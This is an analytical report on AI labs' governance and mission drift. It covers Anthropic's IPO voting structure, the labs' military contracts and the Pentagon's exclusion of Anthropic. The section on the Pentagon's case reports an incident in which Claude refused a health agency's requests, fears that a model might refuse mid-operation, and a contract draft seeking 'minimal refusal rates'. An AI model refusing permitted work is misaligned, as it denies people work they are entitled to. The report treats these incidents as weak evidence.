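| F | Founder LLC, a company made up of the seven co-founders | 50.1 per cent on general matters, including the remaining directors | No |
| A | Public investors and other ordinary shareholders | One vote a share, together 49.9 per cent on general matters | Yes |
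| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Limited matters only | No |

The seven co-founders decide by majority how to vote their single Class F share. Any four of them can therefore direct 50.1 per cent of the votes, although all seven together own only about 10 per cent of the company. Public shareholders also have votes, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* sets out, but they can't outvote the founders. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), a critical commentary, overstated this limit when it concluded that public shareholders would have "zero voice".

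A large enough majority of stockholders can amend the trust's powers as well as abolish it. Eldar and Ørberg think this provision is for extreme circumstances, not ordinary business decisions. thezvi reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. If so, the trust protects the mission well against outside investors but much less well against Anthropic's own leaders and staff. The founders may be more committed to safety than any outside shareholder would be, but they also hold shares worth about $150 billion at the offer price.

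thezvi also describes the trust as a good governance body more than an AI safety body. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health. The board's separate safety and risk committee consists of the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former Trump White House official, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Their experience may help them to question managers, but they would probably depend on others to judge whether a model is dangerous.

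### What the stock market listing changed

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The company and some existing shareholders sold 980 million shares at $83 each, for about $81 billion. Private sales to companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia brought the total to more than $107 billion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The sale valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion.

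A listing normally exposes a company to takeover bids and to pressure from shareholders for higher profits. Anthropic's voting rules block most of this, including the kind of takeover behind the "amoral drift" described in the previous section. A bidder who bought every Class A share would still have only 49.9 per cent of the general votes and could not replace the trust's directors. Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent, each own roughly a tenth of Anthropic but hold large non-voting stakes, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026). They still have influence as suppliers of computing power.

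The same rules also protect managers from criticism. Because the trust elects most directors, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and does not require an independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on that committee. Once most of the founders have gone and the Class F share no longer exists, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which will slow outsiders' efforts to change the board. If someone who doesn't share the mission obtains the trust's share, directors will still have to follow the provisions on Anthropic's public benefit purpose.

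The listing also allowed far more stockholders to sue over the balance between profit and public benefit. In a listed public benefit corporation, stockholders can bring such a case if they own 2 per cent of the shares or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. At the offer price, 2 per cent of Anthropic was worth about $30 billion, while $2 million bought roughly 24,000 shares. Stockholders may well sue on the grounds that Anthropic gives too much weight to its mission, and courts usually defer to directors on such questions.

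Nearly a third of the prospectus consists of warnings to investors, and CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that these include "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic also warns that its public benefit purpose may lead it to delay or abandon business opportunities. Such decisions may conflict even with investors' long-term financial interests, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports that, according to the prospectus, the interests of the trust and the founders may differ from those of other shareholders. The prospectus also warns that voting shareholders may find it difficult to replace directors and managers, as Jarvis (2026) reports in *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*.

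Companies routinely disclaim their ambitions in a prospectus, because investors can sue over promises that turn out to be false. Another passage that critics have emphasized, in which Anthropic gives no assurance that it will achieve its purpose, therefore proves little. The warnings about lost profits are a little more useful to the mission, because shareholders will find it harder to claim they weren't warned if Anthropic later delays a model for safety reasons.

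Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that the public benefit duty might lead some investors to pay less for the shares. No such discount was obvious in November, when Anthropic sold shares at $83, above its target range of $70 to $78, and they closed the first day at $97.17. Investors may think that safety is good for business or that the mission will seldom get in the way of profit, but we can't tell which from the share price.

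OpenAI has not listed yet. In December 2025 it was considering filing as early as the second half of 2026, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025). Axios expected OpenAI's prospectus to be public before Anthropic set a price. By Anthropic's first day of trading, however, OpenAI had postponed its listing until at least 2027, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO* (2026). Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, believes the company will be ready in 2027, The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reported. A listing could therefore fall within the period used here to judge drift, January 2027 to December 2028. OpenAI would then have to publish much more about its finances and governance, and it would have new shareholders with no cap on their profits.

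### Google DeepMind and xAI

Google DeepMind has had no comparable legal change because its mission has no such legal protection. Google bought DeepMind in 2014. The lab's leaders later sought more independence, but Google reportedly ended those talks in 2021. Google's parent company, Alphabet, is an ordinary corporation without a public benefit purpose in its charter. If its managers rewrote DeepMind's mission, no foundation or trust could object. DeepMind's published promises therefore depend on Google's reputation and the influence of the lab's staff.

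xAI began in 2023 as a benefit corporation in Nevada, with a legal duty to consider its effect on society. It had reportedly dropped this status by May 2024, while Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission. The duty was general and contained no specific promise about AI safety, so xAI remains a comparison lab here. It has since become part of SpaceX, which listed in June 2026 with power concentrated in Musk.

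xAI's case shows how easily a company can give up benefit status when its owners agree. Anthropic and OpenAI have added bodies that can resist their investors, which makes a similar change harder for them. But the comparison is also a reason for caution about the status itself. All three companies have claimed it at some point, and they have run their businesses very differently.

### What a change of wording or structure proves

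A change of wording on its own proves only that the lab now describes itself differently. OpenAI's mission statement stayed almost the same in 2019, when it began to take investors' money, and changed completely after it had restructured. Both times, the wording was a poor guide to its conduct. A revision can still matter if it removes a promise that someone could have enforced or checked. "Openly share our plans and capabilities" was such a promise, since an outsider could compare it with what OpenAI published. A promise that a company's technology will "safely" benefit humanity is much harder to check.

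Structural changes matter more because they alter who can make a decision and who gains from it. Removing OpenAI's profit cap increased what investors could earn from putting growth first, but it is not evidence that any director had made that choice. Anthropic's founder share reduces investors' influence but makes the mission depend more on seven people. Neither change is mission drift in itself, because neither is a change in conduct.

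The evidence would be stronger if someone used these powers against the company's financial interests or its leaders' wishes. For example, OpenAI's safety committee could halt a profitable release, or Anthropic's trust could elect a director whom the founders opposed. A long period without such a decision would be ambiguous, because managers might already be acting carefully or nobody might be willing to confront them. The absence of a decision would become evidence of drift if a release clearly broke a published commitment and the people who could stop it did nothing.

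## How did the labs come to sell AI to the military?

In 2018 Google left a Pentagon project after its staff protested, and promised not to build AI weapons. OpenAI banned military uses of its models until January 2024. By May 2026 both companies had agreed to supply AI for the US armed forces' classified networks, the closed computer systems that handle secret work such as mission planning and weapons targeting. Anthropic had worked on such networks since June 2024. Google and OpenAI both changed their published rules before they signed large military contracts.

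### From bans to exceptions

Google worked on Maven, a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage. Roughly 4,000 employees signed a petition against it, according to NeuronFeed. Google then withdrew and published AI principles that ruled out certain kinds of work. The table lists those principles and the main rule changes that followed, including one at Meta, a comparison lab.

| Date | Developer | Old rule | New rule |
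|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | Google | No published limits on military AI | No weapons, and no surveillance that breaks international norms |
| January 2024 | OpenAI | No "military and warfare" uses and no weapons development | No harming people and no developing or using weapons |
| June 2024 | Anthropic | One usage policy for all customers | Exceptions for selected agencies, for example to analyse foreign intelligence |
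| November 2024 | Meta | No military use of its Llama models | US security agencies and their contractors may use them |
| February 2025 | Google | The 2018 limits | No list of forbidden uses, but a promise of human oversight and respect for international law |

Google's 2018 principles ruled out technologies meant to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people", but allowed some military work, in areas such as cybersecurity and training. Google could sell office software to the Pentagon without violating them.

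OpenAI's original ban was broader and covered all military use. The Washington Times (2024) reported that OpenAI rewrote its rules to let its work with the Defense Department proceed, amid confusion about whether that work broke them. The newspaper also reported that the prohibition on weapons was gone, but the new policy still barred users from developing or using weapons. The change removed the blanket ban on military use, which was the part outsiders could check most easily because any contract with an army would break it. Checking whether a contract breaks a ban on harming people requires knowing what the army does with the model.

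Anthropic kept its general policy but made exceptions for some government agencies. In June 2024 it announced that its bans on designing or using weapons would still apply to those agencies. It was the first developer of advanced AI to supply government bodies doing classified work, according to TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI*, which draws on BBC reporting. In November 2024 it formed a partnership with Palantir, a data-analysis company that works for armed forces and intelligence agencies. TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia* notes that Claude then reached classified settings largely through Palantir's Maven platform. The platform grew out of the project that Google had left. The BBC's sources said that Claude and other models on the platform helped analysts identify potential targets. This work comes close to breaching the ban on using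 weapons, though Anthropic can argue that a human still chose the target and fired the weapon. The public cannot see all the exceptions in Anthropic's contracts.

By then the whole industry was moving into military work. *The new 'land grab' for AI companies* (Hays, 2024) applied that phrase to military contracts and named companies from Meta to OpenAI. On 4 December 2024 OpenAI announced a partnership with Anduril, a maker of drones and other military technology, to build systems that protect US soldiers from drone attacks. GZERO Media reported that some employees raised ethical concerns internally, but Sam Altman said the company was proud to help keep soldiers safe. OpenAI's policy did not spell out a difference between defensive and offensive weapons, so the partnership depended on the company's own distinction.

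Google dropped its pledges two months later. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and his colleague James Manyika explained in a blog post that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. AI capabilities and relations with Russia and China had changed since 2018, so Google has a case for calling this adaptation. The case is weaker for the pledge on surveillance, which Google dropped at the same time. Competition between countries might explain why a company would reconsider building weapons, but it doesn't obviously require surveillance that breaks international norms. Of all the changes in the table, Google's is the clearest departure from a specific promise.

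### The prototype contracts of 2025

On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts with Google, Anthropic and xAI alongside OpenAI, each worth up to $200 million (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). OpenAI had received its award earlier that summer (Maginative, *Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI just scored the DoD’s Biggest AI Deal Yet*). The Pentagon committed just under $2 million of the possible $200 million when it made that award. The companies were to develop "agentic" workflows, in which AI carries out several steps of a task with little supervision.

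All four deals were prototype "other transaction" agreements, which, as The Decoder explains, fall outside the standard federal procurement rules. Bowne (2023), a US military lawyer, makes the case for this form of contract in his doctoral thesis, *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*. He argues that ordinary procurement law is one of the biggest obstacles to the Pentagon working with AI firms. Civilian industry pays for most AI research, so the Pentagon has to attract companies that have plenty of other customers. These companies prefer contracts they can negotiate quickly and revise as the technology changes.

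Flexible contracts are also harder for outsiders to follow. The Pentagon can commit up to $500 million to a single such agreement without notifying Congress, according to Infobae's *El Pentágono acelera sus compras de IA militar* (2026), reporting on a Wired investigation. An expert told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) that the agreements were well suited to sweetheart deals. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told DefenseScoop that testing and risk assessment normally take much longer than the Pentagon had allowed for these four contracts. The department had also recently halved the office that tests its weapons.

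The Pentagon's requirements changed after the labs had signed. Towards the end of the Biden administration, one of the Pentagon's AI purchasing programmes invited products that promoted a culture of responsible AI. In 2026 the same programme asked for technology to increase the lethality of US forces, and for AI agents that could help select targets. Infobae traces the new priorities to a memo that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed on 9 January 2026. A lab could therefore become more involved in combat without changing any of its own rules.

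xAI, a comparison lab, received the same size of contract as the three mission-driven labs. Their promises made no visible difference to whether they would work for the Pentagon. Any difference had to come from the limits they set on the work.

### Classified networks

In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted to move these tools onto classified networks and use them for "all lawful purposes". Under that standard, the law, not the developer's usage policy, limits what the armed forces may do with a model. OpenAI first met the standard in unclassified work. On 9 February it announced that ChatGPT would join GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for military staff. *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that the company had spent months considering whether its employees would accept this.

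Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon moved to exclude it. OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified networks on 27 February. *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* (Glover, 2026) notes that OpenAI's government work had previously all been unclassified. Altman later described the deal as "definitely rushed". Axios' *OpenAI reaches agreement with Pentagon to use AI models* (2026) reported that he wrote in a memo to staff that it might not "look good" in the short term but that he wanted to do the right thing.

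xAI also agreed to supply classified networks. Google followed on 27 April by amending its existing contract, and on 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies: Google, OpenAI, SpaceX (which now owns xAI), Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle, Nvidia and the start-up Reflection. The announcement overstates how much was new. OpenAI said its entry referred to the February deal, and a Pentagon official told the Los Angeles Times for *Google, Nvidia and other tech titans sign AI deal with the Pentagon* (2026) that some of the companies did not yet have formal contracts. Amazon and Microsoft had worked on classified systems for years.

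Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that relying on one supplier would have been irresponsible, according to Newsmax's *Pentagon Makes Deals With 7 Tech Firms for AI on Classified Systems* (2026). Using several suppliers is sensible for any large buyer, and it also leaves each lab with less bargaining power.

### The released contract records

Much of what the public knows about these agreements comes from a lawsuit that the news site The Intercept brought under the US Freedom of Information Act, with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes the more than 400 pages of contracts and amendments that The Intercept obtained. The Intercept is a critic of the companies and has a separate copyright case against OpenAI, but it quotes the documents directly.

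In the 2025 contracts, all four companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The planned uses ranged from logistics and intelligence to automated decision-making and "warfighting". Beyond supplying software, the companies agreed to advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy, forecast risks from coming models and take part in simulated crises. Google was also to brief officials on how adversaries use AI and lead seminars on using it responsibly. In return, the companies could receive military test data and briefings on missions and threats, which could inform how they developed their technology.

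The records show that the labs accepted work close to the fighting well before they argued in public about where to set limits. Sophia Goodfriend, who studies military AI at the University of Cambridge, told The Intercept that the records cast doubt on those limits, because companies claiming firm red lines on autonomous weapons had already signed contracts to build "autonomous systems" for the military. The phrase is weaker evidence than she suggests. The contracts list autonomous systems among the areas in which the companies would refine their models, and the term also covers self-driving supply trucks.

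OpenAI's amendment of 27 February goes further than the earlier contracts. It provides for company engineers to help government staff use the system, including in "warfighting support settings" such as the combatant commands that run US military operations. OpenAI presents its staff as a safeguard, but an engineer whose job is to make a system useful to a commander is badly placed to object to how the commander uses it. OpenAI also promised to involve safety researchers with security clearance, who would have more reason to object.

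The most disputed passage appears in an earlier version of OpenAI's contract, which the Pentagon labelled P00003. It calls for a model with "minimal refusal rates", one that rarely turns down a request. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and a model might refuse to discuss explosives even with a bomb-disposal team, so the Pentagon had an ordinary reason to want fewer refusals. But refusals are one of the few safeguards that work without anyone at the company monitoring how the model is used.

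*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports conflicting evidence on whether OpenAI accepted the clause. On 6 February, OpenAI and the government signed a document that indicates agreement to a version called P00003. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and no document it received was marked as a draft. A government lawyer confirmed that the signed version was the one with the clause, but withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. OpenAI says it rejected the Pentagon's proposed wording and that the final contract does not contain it. The Pentagon also calls the document a draft.

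Both accounts fit the known facts, because a draft and a final version could have the same number. The amendment of 27 February is too heavily redacted to show which account is right, but an unredacted copy of the signed P00003 would. If OpenAI's account is right, it turned down a large customer's request to weaken a safeguard, which counts in its favour.

The government also redacted its descriptions of the products it added as the contracts grew, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. It removed all the text of the "System Oversight" section in OpenAI's February amendment. The documents released for Google and xAI contain no such section, but their agreements for classified networks, which the government had not yet released, may have one. Google, xAI and Anthropic did not answer The Intercept's questions. OpenAI replied that its signed agreement reflects its public red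 lines.

### Do the limits bind the government?

OpenAI and Google both say the Pentagon won't use their models for mass domestic surveillance or to let weapons operate without human control. Their contracts support these assurances to different degrees. OpenAI published extracts from its contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. The wording of Google's contract is less certain because it was leaked to The Information, and Business Standard's *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon for defense works* repeats it secondhand.

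| Subject | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | "All lawful purposes" | "Any lawful government purpose" |
| Domestic surveillance | "Shall not be intentionally used" for surveillance of US persons, including through purchased personal data | "Not intended for, and should not be used for" mass surveillance "without appropriate human oversight and control" |
| Autonomous weapons | Will not independently direct them where law, regulation or department policy requires human control | The same "should not" wording, which also covers target selection |
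| Safety settings | OpenAI keeps control of them | Google helps to adjust them at the government's request |
| Power to object | OpenAI can end the contract if the government breaks it | Google gains no right to control or veto lawful operational decisions |

Google's clause mostly states an intention. It says "should not", which reads more like advice than the "shall not" that normally creates a duty in a contract. Its wording on human oversight may apply to surveillance as well as weapons, in which case the clause would allow mass surveillance that a human supervises. Google would also have no veto over the Pentagon's lawful decisions, even if it thought they breached the clause. The Decoder reports that legal experts see the safety clauses as toothless. The clause may still carry some weight in a dispute between the parties, and it covers target selection, which OpenAI's published wording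 does not.

OpenAI's clause on weapons limits how the Pentagon can use the model, but the government decides most of what the limit covers. The Pentagon may not use the model to direct a weapon independently where "law, regulation, or Department policy" requires human control. The main policy is a 2023 directive that calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force and does not ban autonomous weapons. Where the rules allow a weapon to act alone, the clause adds no further restriction. OpenAI says the contract fixes these rules as they stood when it signed, so later changes would not loosen them. The published text supports this for the directive, which it cites by date, but its general reference to law, regulation and policy has no date.

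The wording on surveillance is stronger, at least since OpenAI and the Pentagon added to it on 2 March. The original text forbade only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. The addition rules out deliberate tracking of Americans, including with personal data that the government buys. US agencies can buy some data, such as location records from phone apps, that they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain, so the contract appears to forbid something that the law may permit. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" still leave room for data about Americans that the military collects while looking for something else. Intelligence agencies within the department, such as the National Security Agency, need a separate agreement to use the models.

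Enforcing a binding clause also requires noticing when the other side breaks it. OpenAI supplies its models to the Pentagon only through the cloud and runs classifiers, programs that detect forbidden requests. It argues that cloud-only access makes autonomous weapons impossible, since a weapon would need a model running on the device itself. That is too confident, because a model in the cloud could rank targets for another system to attack, and a classifier may not be able to identify the purpose of a request to sort a list of names. If OpenAI did discover a breach, its remedy would be to end the contract, which could lead to the kind of exclusion that Anthropic faced.

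The labs may have had room to ask for more safeguards. Michael said that safeguards were "negotiable" with every company, according to the Los Angeles Times. Newsmax reported that at least one of the companies in the May announcement got a clause calling for human oversight of missions in which AI acts autonomously or semi-autonomously.

### The labs' reasons

The labs mainly argue that democracies should lead in military AI. Potential adversaries are adding AI to their armed forces, and commercial labs build the best models. If those labs refuse to sell to a democratic government, its soldiers will have worse tools than their opponents. OpenAI adds that AI developers need to work closely with the democratic process because AI will bring new dangers. This fits the defence officials' view that elected governments, not suppliers, should decide how armed forces use AI.

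The argument depends on the government staying accountable for what it does with the technology. Researchers at the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute that works on civil liberties, write that Congress and the public often cannot see whether the military keeps to the laws of war when it uses AI. The Pentagon itself may be unable to check some systems properly, because suppliers treat the systems' workings as trade secrets. It has also cut back on testing major weapons and assessing the risk to civilians. These problems are reasons for stronger public control and don't show that a democracy should go without AI, but they weaken the claim that a lab can leave the hard questions to the democratic process.

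The labs also argue that they can influence how the armed forces use AI only by supplying it. The strongest evidence for this is the surveillance clause, which OpenAI got the Pentagon to tighten within days of signing, though public criticism of the deal probably helped. OpenAI also asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every lab, which could have set a minimum standard for the industry. Google's later agreement is reportedly weaker on surveillance, so OpenAI's terms did not become that standard.

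Anthropic's experience counts against the argument. US forces used Claude in the war against Iran, including for "target identification", according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by The Intercept. Anthropic had insisted on firmer limits than its rivals, but when Bloomberg asked its chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the military had used the company's tools in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know. A supplier can therefore influence the rules and still know very little about how the armed forces apply them.

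A lab can also shape military AI by turning down particular projects. In February 2026, Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build swarms of autonomous drones that obey spoken commands. Tom's Hardware reports that the withdrawal followed an internal ethics review. Google gave up only a chance of winning the money, so the sacrifice was fairly small. But the withdrawal suggests that people inside the company could still stop weapons work a year after Google dropped its published pledge.

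### Objections from employees and critics

In April 2026 more than 580 Google employees asked their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse classified work. They wrote that because the work is secret, Google's technology could cause harm without their knowledge, and that the company could rule this out only by rejecting all such work. Google confirmed its agreement with the Pentagon the next day, according to The Next Web. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, replied to the employees in a memo that the company had "proudly worked with defense departments since Google's earliest days", Value the Markets' *Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest* reported. He also repeated that current AI was unsuitable for mass domestic surveillance or for weapons without human oversight, but did not explain how Google would check what happened on a secret network.

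The 2018 petition had about seven times as many signatures as the 2026 letter, and Google gave in to it. The drop may mean that more employees now accept defence work, or that they doubted a letter would change anything or feared for their jobs. The number of signatures does not show which of these explanations apply.

For a thesis dated February 2023, Bowne surveyed decision-makers at commercial AI firms, interviewed some of them, and found that the industry regards the Defense Department as an attractive customer despite its contracting rules. The thesis predates all the agreements described here and was written under a different administration. Its survey covered business leaders at firms of all sizes, so we can infer little from it about researchers at the largest labs. The finding also doesn't show whether respondents trusted the department to use AI ethically or were willing to help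 it kill people, which Bowne asked about separately.

Khlaaf objects to the advice that labs give the Pentagon under the 2025 contracts. She told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they forecast the risks of their own products, and that they tend to stress speculative dangers, such as human extinction, that make the products look powerful. She would rely on independent assessors instead. The labs can fairly answer that they know their models better than anyone else. An independent assessor would still need their help, but would have less to gain from a reassuring result.

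A Google director resigned in June 2026 over the Pentagon contracts. *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (Collins, 2026) reports that the decision had become "unavoidable". In October two researchers left Google DeepMind over its military work, and the BBC reported that other staff had left or were preparing to leave, according to *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (EconoTimes, 2026). The company loses staff over this work, and each resignation leaves one fewer person inside to oppose the next contract.

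## What happened when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms?

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US armed forces use its Claude models for all lawful purposes. It insisted on keeping two restrictions, on lethal weapons that act without human control and on mass surveillance of Americans. President Donald Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products. The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a finding that lets the government keep a supplier out of defence systems and contractors' work. A federal court in California struck down most of these measures in August, but an appeals court in Washington upheld one of them in September. Anthropic was still contesting that ruling in late November.

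### The two restrictions

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of the dispute and sets out the facts that neither side contested. The Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a version of the model for national security work, since March 2025. Anthropic's rules for military users already permitted offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025, during talks about adding Claude to the GenAI.mil platform, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions, but not those on lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans.

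Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the two restrictions on different grounds. He wrote that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. That objection would weaken as models improved. On surveillance, he argued that staying within the law would not be enough because lawmakers had not anticipated what AI can do. For example, software can track millions of people through purchased location records that no team of analysts would have time to read. Anthropic also called mass domestic surveillance a violation of fundamental rights, according to Harris and Cho in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, an analysis written for Congress, and better models would not resolve that objection.

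Both restrictions existed only in the contract. Anthropic can't see what the Pentagon asks Claude to do and has no technical means of blocking a forbidden use. Even if the Pentagon had accepted the restrictions, Anthropic would have had to trust it to obey them.

### From negotiation to exclusion

Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, exchanged emails and draft clauses from December 2025 until 4 March 2026. Lin called these private talks respectful. In January, Amodei published an essay calling for firm limits on how democracies use AI, and news reports soon described the two sides' positions.

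On 24 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told Amodei that Anthropic's concerns were "understandable", but that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would either bar it from working with the department and its partners or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that these threats conflict, because barring the company implies that it endangers national security, while forcing it to supply Claude implies that it is essential.

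Amodei publicly refused the terms on 26 February. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The next day, just over an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the armed forces could do any business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence.

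On 3 March Hegseth made two formal designations. One used section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code, a defence procurement law that lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems. The other used the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA), which lets agencies exclude a supplier from their contracts and subcontracts. The government had previously applied the label only to foreign companies, according to *Anthropic and the Pentagon*, an essay by the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders on Schneier on Security. On the morning of 4 March, Michael sent Amodei revised contract language and wrote that "we are very close here", but the two sides never reached an agreement.

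### The Pentagon's case

Defence officials extended their argument about elected government to individual operations, saying that a supplier's restrictions could determine which lawful operations went ahead. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting in December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a restriction. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but a commander under attack would have to wait for the company to answer the phone.

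The Pentagon also feared that Claude itself might refuse a request during an operation and that people might die as a result. It cited a 2025 incident in which Claude refused requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and an Anthropic executive who had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) defended the Pentagon's position for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objected to a critical supplier keeping control over lawful military uses.

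Neither incident is strong evidence of the danger. The health agency was using the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to solve the problem. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to the operation the executive had asked about. Anthropic can't switch off or alter a model the Pentagon has installed, and the Pentagon tests each new version before using it. Still, no test can cover every request a model will receive in a war, so the Pentagon has to place some trust in the company that trained the model. If it lacks that trust, it has a good reason to buy from another company.

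It is less clear that the Pentagon also needed a designation. In March Lin wrote that the department "could just stop using Claude" (quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*). One argument for the designation is that contractors use Claude too, so the model could still end up in the systems they supply. This would justify keeping Claude out of work for the Pentagon, but not ordering contractors to end unrelated business with Anthropic.

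### Why two courts disagreed

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March. The California case challenged the public orders by Trump and Hegseth and the designation under section 3252. Lin suspended these measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The other case challenged the FASCSA designation in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. That court ruled two to one for the government on 25 September.

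The two laws are worded differently. Section 3252 concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it. Lin concluded that Section 3252 requires a bad motive and that Anthropic had none. As the law firm Steptoe explains in *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the appeals court did not dispute this. But FASCSA covers anyone who may "otherwise manipulate" a product, and the majority took "manipulate" to include arranging, operating or controlling it. On that reading, a developer that trains a model can pose a risk without hostile intent. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought FASCSA also required malice.

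The majority's reading could cover many suppliers. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, another law firm, asks in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) whether a cloud company would be a supply-chain risk if it threatened to cut off a government department over unpaid bills.

The courts also disagreed about why the government acted. To prove First Amendment retaliation, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government could still win by proving that it would have acted the same way without the speech.

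Lin found that Anthropic had met this test. Hegseth had attacked the company's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his announcement, and Michael had complained in a memo of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The Pentagon had not treated the restrictions as a security risk in the two years they had been in place, and had granted Anthropic a top-secret clearance during that time. The D.C. Circuit agreed that Anthropic had engaged in protected speech and suffered harm, but saw no causal link between the two, holding that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term.

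Because the laws differ, each court could be right about what the law it applied requires. Their findings on motive are harder to reconcile, since Hegseth made both designations on the same day in the same dispute. Lin had before her Trump's and Hegseth's public orders, which contain the most openly hostile language. Michael's continued negotiations also support her view, because officials who feared sabotage would have had little reason to keep seeking a contract.

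The appeals court deferred more to the government. It required only that Hegseth's judgement be reasonable, and it thought the two incidents were enough to support his concern. Writing for the majority, Judge Gregory Katsas described the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and making operations fail (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority also excused the lack of a hearing before the designation because the war against Iran began within days, although Lin had found no such urgency.

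The rulings matter to Anthropic's business but not to the question of mission drift, because a penalty tests a lab's commitment equally whether or not it is lawful.

### After the appeals court's ruling

The Pentagon can now remove Claude from its own systems and keep it out of contractors' work for the department, but it can't stop contractors from doing other business with Anthropic. In mid-October, Steptoe noted that the Pentagon had still not posted the formal order it needed to apply the exclusion broadly.

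On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. Its main argument was that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one covering every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). Former CIA director Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request (Foretek, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*, 2026). On 18 November the government asked the court to refuse, saying that the case raised no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

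Requests for a rehearing usually fail, though Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer think the dissent and the conflict with Lin's ruling improve the odds. Morse (2026) thinks, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, that a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, a small basis for a forecast.

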